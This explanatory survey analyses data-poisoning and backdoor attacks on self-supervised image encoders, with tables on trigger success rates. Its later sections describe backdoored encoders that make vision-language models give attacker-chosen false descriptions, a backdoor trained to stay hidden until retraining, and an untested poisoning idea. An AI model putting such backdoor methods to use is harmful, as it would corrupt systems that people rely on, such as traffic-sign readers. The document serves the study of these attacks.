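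Poisoned truck images may still have a predictable effect on a classifier that has no "truck" label, as long as it has labels for other vehicles. But an attacker who specifically wants the classifier to predict "bus" can't count on that result.

### Typical, varied or random trucks

An attacker who has more pictures of a category than the attack needs must choose among them. Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing pictures within the target category. In the first, they chose at random. In the second, they chose the pictures closest to the category's center in the feature space, which favors typical pictures. In the third, they divided the category into one group per poison needed and chose the most central picture of each group, which gives a more varied set.

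| Collection | Choice of pictures | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Typical | 57.1% | 47.4% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Varied | 31.2% | 52.6% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Typical | 78.1% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Varied | 54.6% | 64.7% | 53.9% |

Choosing images at random worked best on CIFAR-10 with all three training methods. Li and colleagues suggest that a random sample represents a simple category well, while no single selection method suits the more complex categories of CIFAR-100.

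A simpler explanation for the CIFAR-100 results may be that the gaps of 22 to 30 points between the rows are due to chance. The random row repeats the success rates from the main test, which used 500 poisons, and a CIFAR-100 category has 500 training pictures. If Li and colleagues chose from those pictures, all three methods must have selected every one of them, so the poisons were identical. Some of the gaps on CIFAR-10 are no larger and could also be due to chance, but the 54-point gap between random and varied pictures with SimCLR is much larger. Li and colleagues don't say how many pictures they chose from, so this is a guess.

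Random choice is also the easiest method, since it requires no encoder and no knowledge of the later task.

### Cars that become speed limits

Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, counted how many triggered pictures were classified into each category when the downstream categories were unrelated to the poisoned pictures. Their trigger also changes a picture's frequencies, but only frequencies that survive blurring and similar filters. They set each of these frequencies to a fixed value, so the visible change differs from picture to picture. They put the trigger on automobile pictures in CIFAR-10, trained encoders with SimCLR and MoCo v2, and used the encoders to build classifiers for three image collections. They don't say how many automobile pictures carried the trigger.

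The table shows which category the pictures with the trigger went into, and how many of them a clean encoder put there.

| Downstream collection | Training method | Category hit | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | Automobile | 9.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | Automobile | 9.3% | 91.6% |
| STL-10 | SimCLR | Car | 2.7% | 99.7% |
| STL-10 | MoCo v2 | Car | 3.1% | 99.8% |
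| GTSRB | SimCLR | Speed limit 30 | 12.6% | 95.6% |
| GTSRB | MoCo v2 | Speed limit 100 | 8.4% | 94.6% |

On STL-10, the classifier labeled pictures with the trigger as cars, the category the attacker had poisoned, because STL-10 also includes cars. On GTSRB, the classifier labeled them as a single traffic sign almost as reliably, although a car looks nothing like a speed-limit sign. Poisoning had apparently gathered the pictures with the trigger in one small region of the feature space, and the traffic-sign classifier labeled that region as one sign.

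The sign differed between the two encoders. The training method may have caused the difference, but so may the random start of training, since there was only one encoder per method. Yue and colleagues write that the attacker learns the category only after the model is in use, so they call the attack on GTSRB untargeted.

A clean encoder put only 8% to 13% of the pictures with the trigger into these two signs, so the trigger alone doesn't explain the result. The trigger alone might still have pushed pictures into a third sign, but Yue and colleagues give no figure for that.

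### How much the attacker has to know

These experiments mix three aims that require the attacker to know different amounts about the downstream categories in advance. An attacker may want the classifier to make any mistake, to make the same mistake every time, or to give one particular wrong answer.

| Aim | What the attacker must know before training | What the attacker must do later | Best evidence |
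|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | Nothing about the later categories | Add the trigger | Accuracy of 20.5% instead of 55.7% on CIFAR-10 |
| One wrong category, found out later | Nothing about the later categories | Query the classifier to see which category it is | About 95% of pictures in one traffic sign |
| One wrong category, chosen beforehand | That the later user will have this category | Add the trigger | More than 99% of pictures in "car" on STL-10 |

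Lowering accuracy in general is the least demanding goal. The poisons don't have to come from one category, since random poisons lowered accuracy in some earlier tests, though those from a single category usually lowered it more. This may be enough for an attacker who only wants a filter to miss certain pictures, but it is not enough for one who wants to pass a face check as a particular employee.

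An attacker with access to the classifier can find the category afterwards in a few attempts. If the classifier assigns 95% of the pictures with the trigger to one traffic sign, ten test pictures will almost certainly reveal which one. The harder problem is that the attacker can't choose the category. A car that reads signs with the trigger as a speed limit of 30 will drive slowly, but it may kill someone if it reads them as a limit of 100. If the developer trains a new encoder on the same pictures, the category may change, and the attacker has to test again.

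To target a chosen category, the attacker must predict that the user's categories will include it, but doesn't need to know as much as the experiments often assume. An attacker targeting cars doesn't need to know who the user is or which labeled pictures they will collect. The user's categories are likely to include cars but unlikely to include an obscure breed of dog. An attacker who would accept any vehicle can predict less precisely, as the truck example suggests, and one who plants separate triggers for several categories can make several guesses.

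Dai and colleagues describe CTRL, Noisy Alignment and the 2021 attack as independent of the downstream categories, because the trigger steers pictures towards a category in the training collection. This is correct for where the pictures land in the feature space, but it doesn't cover the label a later classifier gives that region. Their tests of attack success used the same categories for training and classification, and they describe Noisy Alignment as needing the target category in the downstream collection.

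Dai and colleagues wanted to use triggers as watermarks, so that the owner of a dataset could show that somebody had trained on it. The distinction hardly matters for this purpose. The owner can't foresee the later categories but only needs the trigger to cause a measurable change in the model's answers or features, so even a backdoor that fails most of the time could be enough.

### Attacks since 2025

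Most recent attacks described as working without knowledge of the downstream task alter the encoder instead of the training data. *DSBA* and *FIDA* do this, and both still use reference images to choose their targets.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes an attack on encoders that supply features to a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures in words. The attacker starts with a clean encoder and any set of pictures, chooses one target picture, and retrains the encoder so that the trigger makes the language model give a false description chosen by the attacker. The attacker does not need to know anything about the language model or its tasks, and does not have to guess any categories, because the model answers in free text.

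The attacker in *Poison-then-Hide* has to know more, because the attack requires anticipating the kind of task the user will choose and the meaning of the target category. The user retrains the whole encoder on clean pictures, which wipes out many backdoors. To make the backdoor survive, the attacker collects pictures for a similar task and simulates the user's retraining on them. The attacker then trains the encoder on both the ordinary task and the backdoor, and finally trains it to ignore the trigger until someone retrains it. The paper doesn't claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks.

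In one test, the attacker used RESISC, a collection of aerial and satellite pictures, while the user retrained the encoder on another such collection, UC Merced. Both have a category called "parking lot". With a standard network, ResNet-50, the trigger caused 87.5% of the pictures from other categories to be classified as "parking lot". The rate was at most 17.9% for three older attacks with a chosen target.

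The same test included NeuBA, an older attack that ties the trigger to particular features without choosing a category. NeuBA's encoder misclassified 12.7% of pictures with the trigger and 12.3% of clean ones, so the trigger had almost no effect. On pictures of tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data, the figures were 15.7% with the trigger and 15.6% without it. NeuBA relies on the user leaving part of the encoder unchanged, which the user in this test didn't do. An attacker who doesn't need to know the categories may therefore still need to predict how the user will train.

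Among attacks that only poison data, the strongest recent one on ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment, still starts from a chosen task and category. BLTO, a 2024 attack, trains a second network to make the trigger and also uses pictures of the target category. In Dai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it succeeded more than 90% of the time with all four training methods. But *Noisy Alignment* found that BLTO's trigger fooled classifiers built on clean encoders 80% to 90% of the time, because the altered pictures strongly resemble the target category. Much of BLTO's success on CIFAR-10 may therefore not depend on poisoning. Such a trigger could work on any classifier that has the target category, but the attacker would still have to guess that the classifier has it.

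Nobody seems to have tried to make a vision-language model give a chosen false description by poisoning only the unlabeled pictures used to train its encoder. An attacker could, for example, put the trigger on pictures of beaches and later check whether the model describes other pictures with the trigger as beaches. The attacker would still need beach pictures, but wouldn't have to guess the downstream categories.
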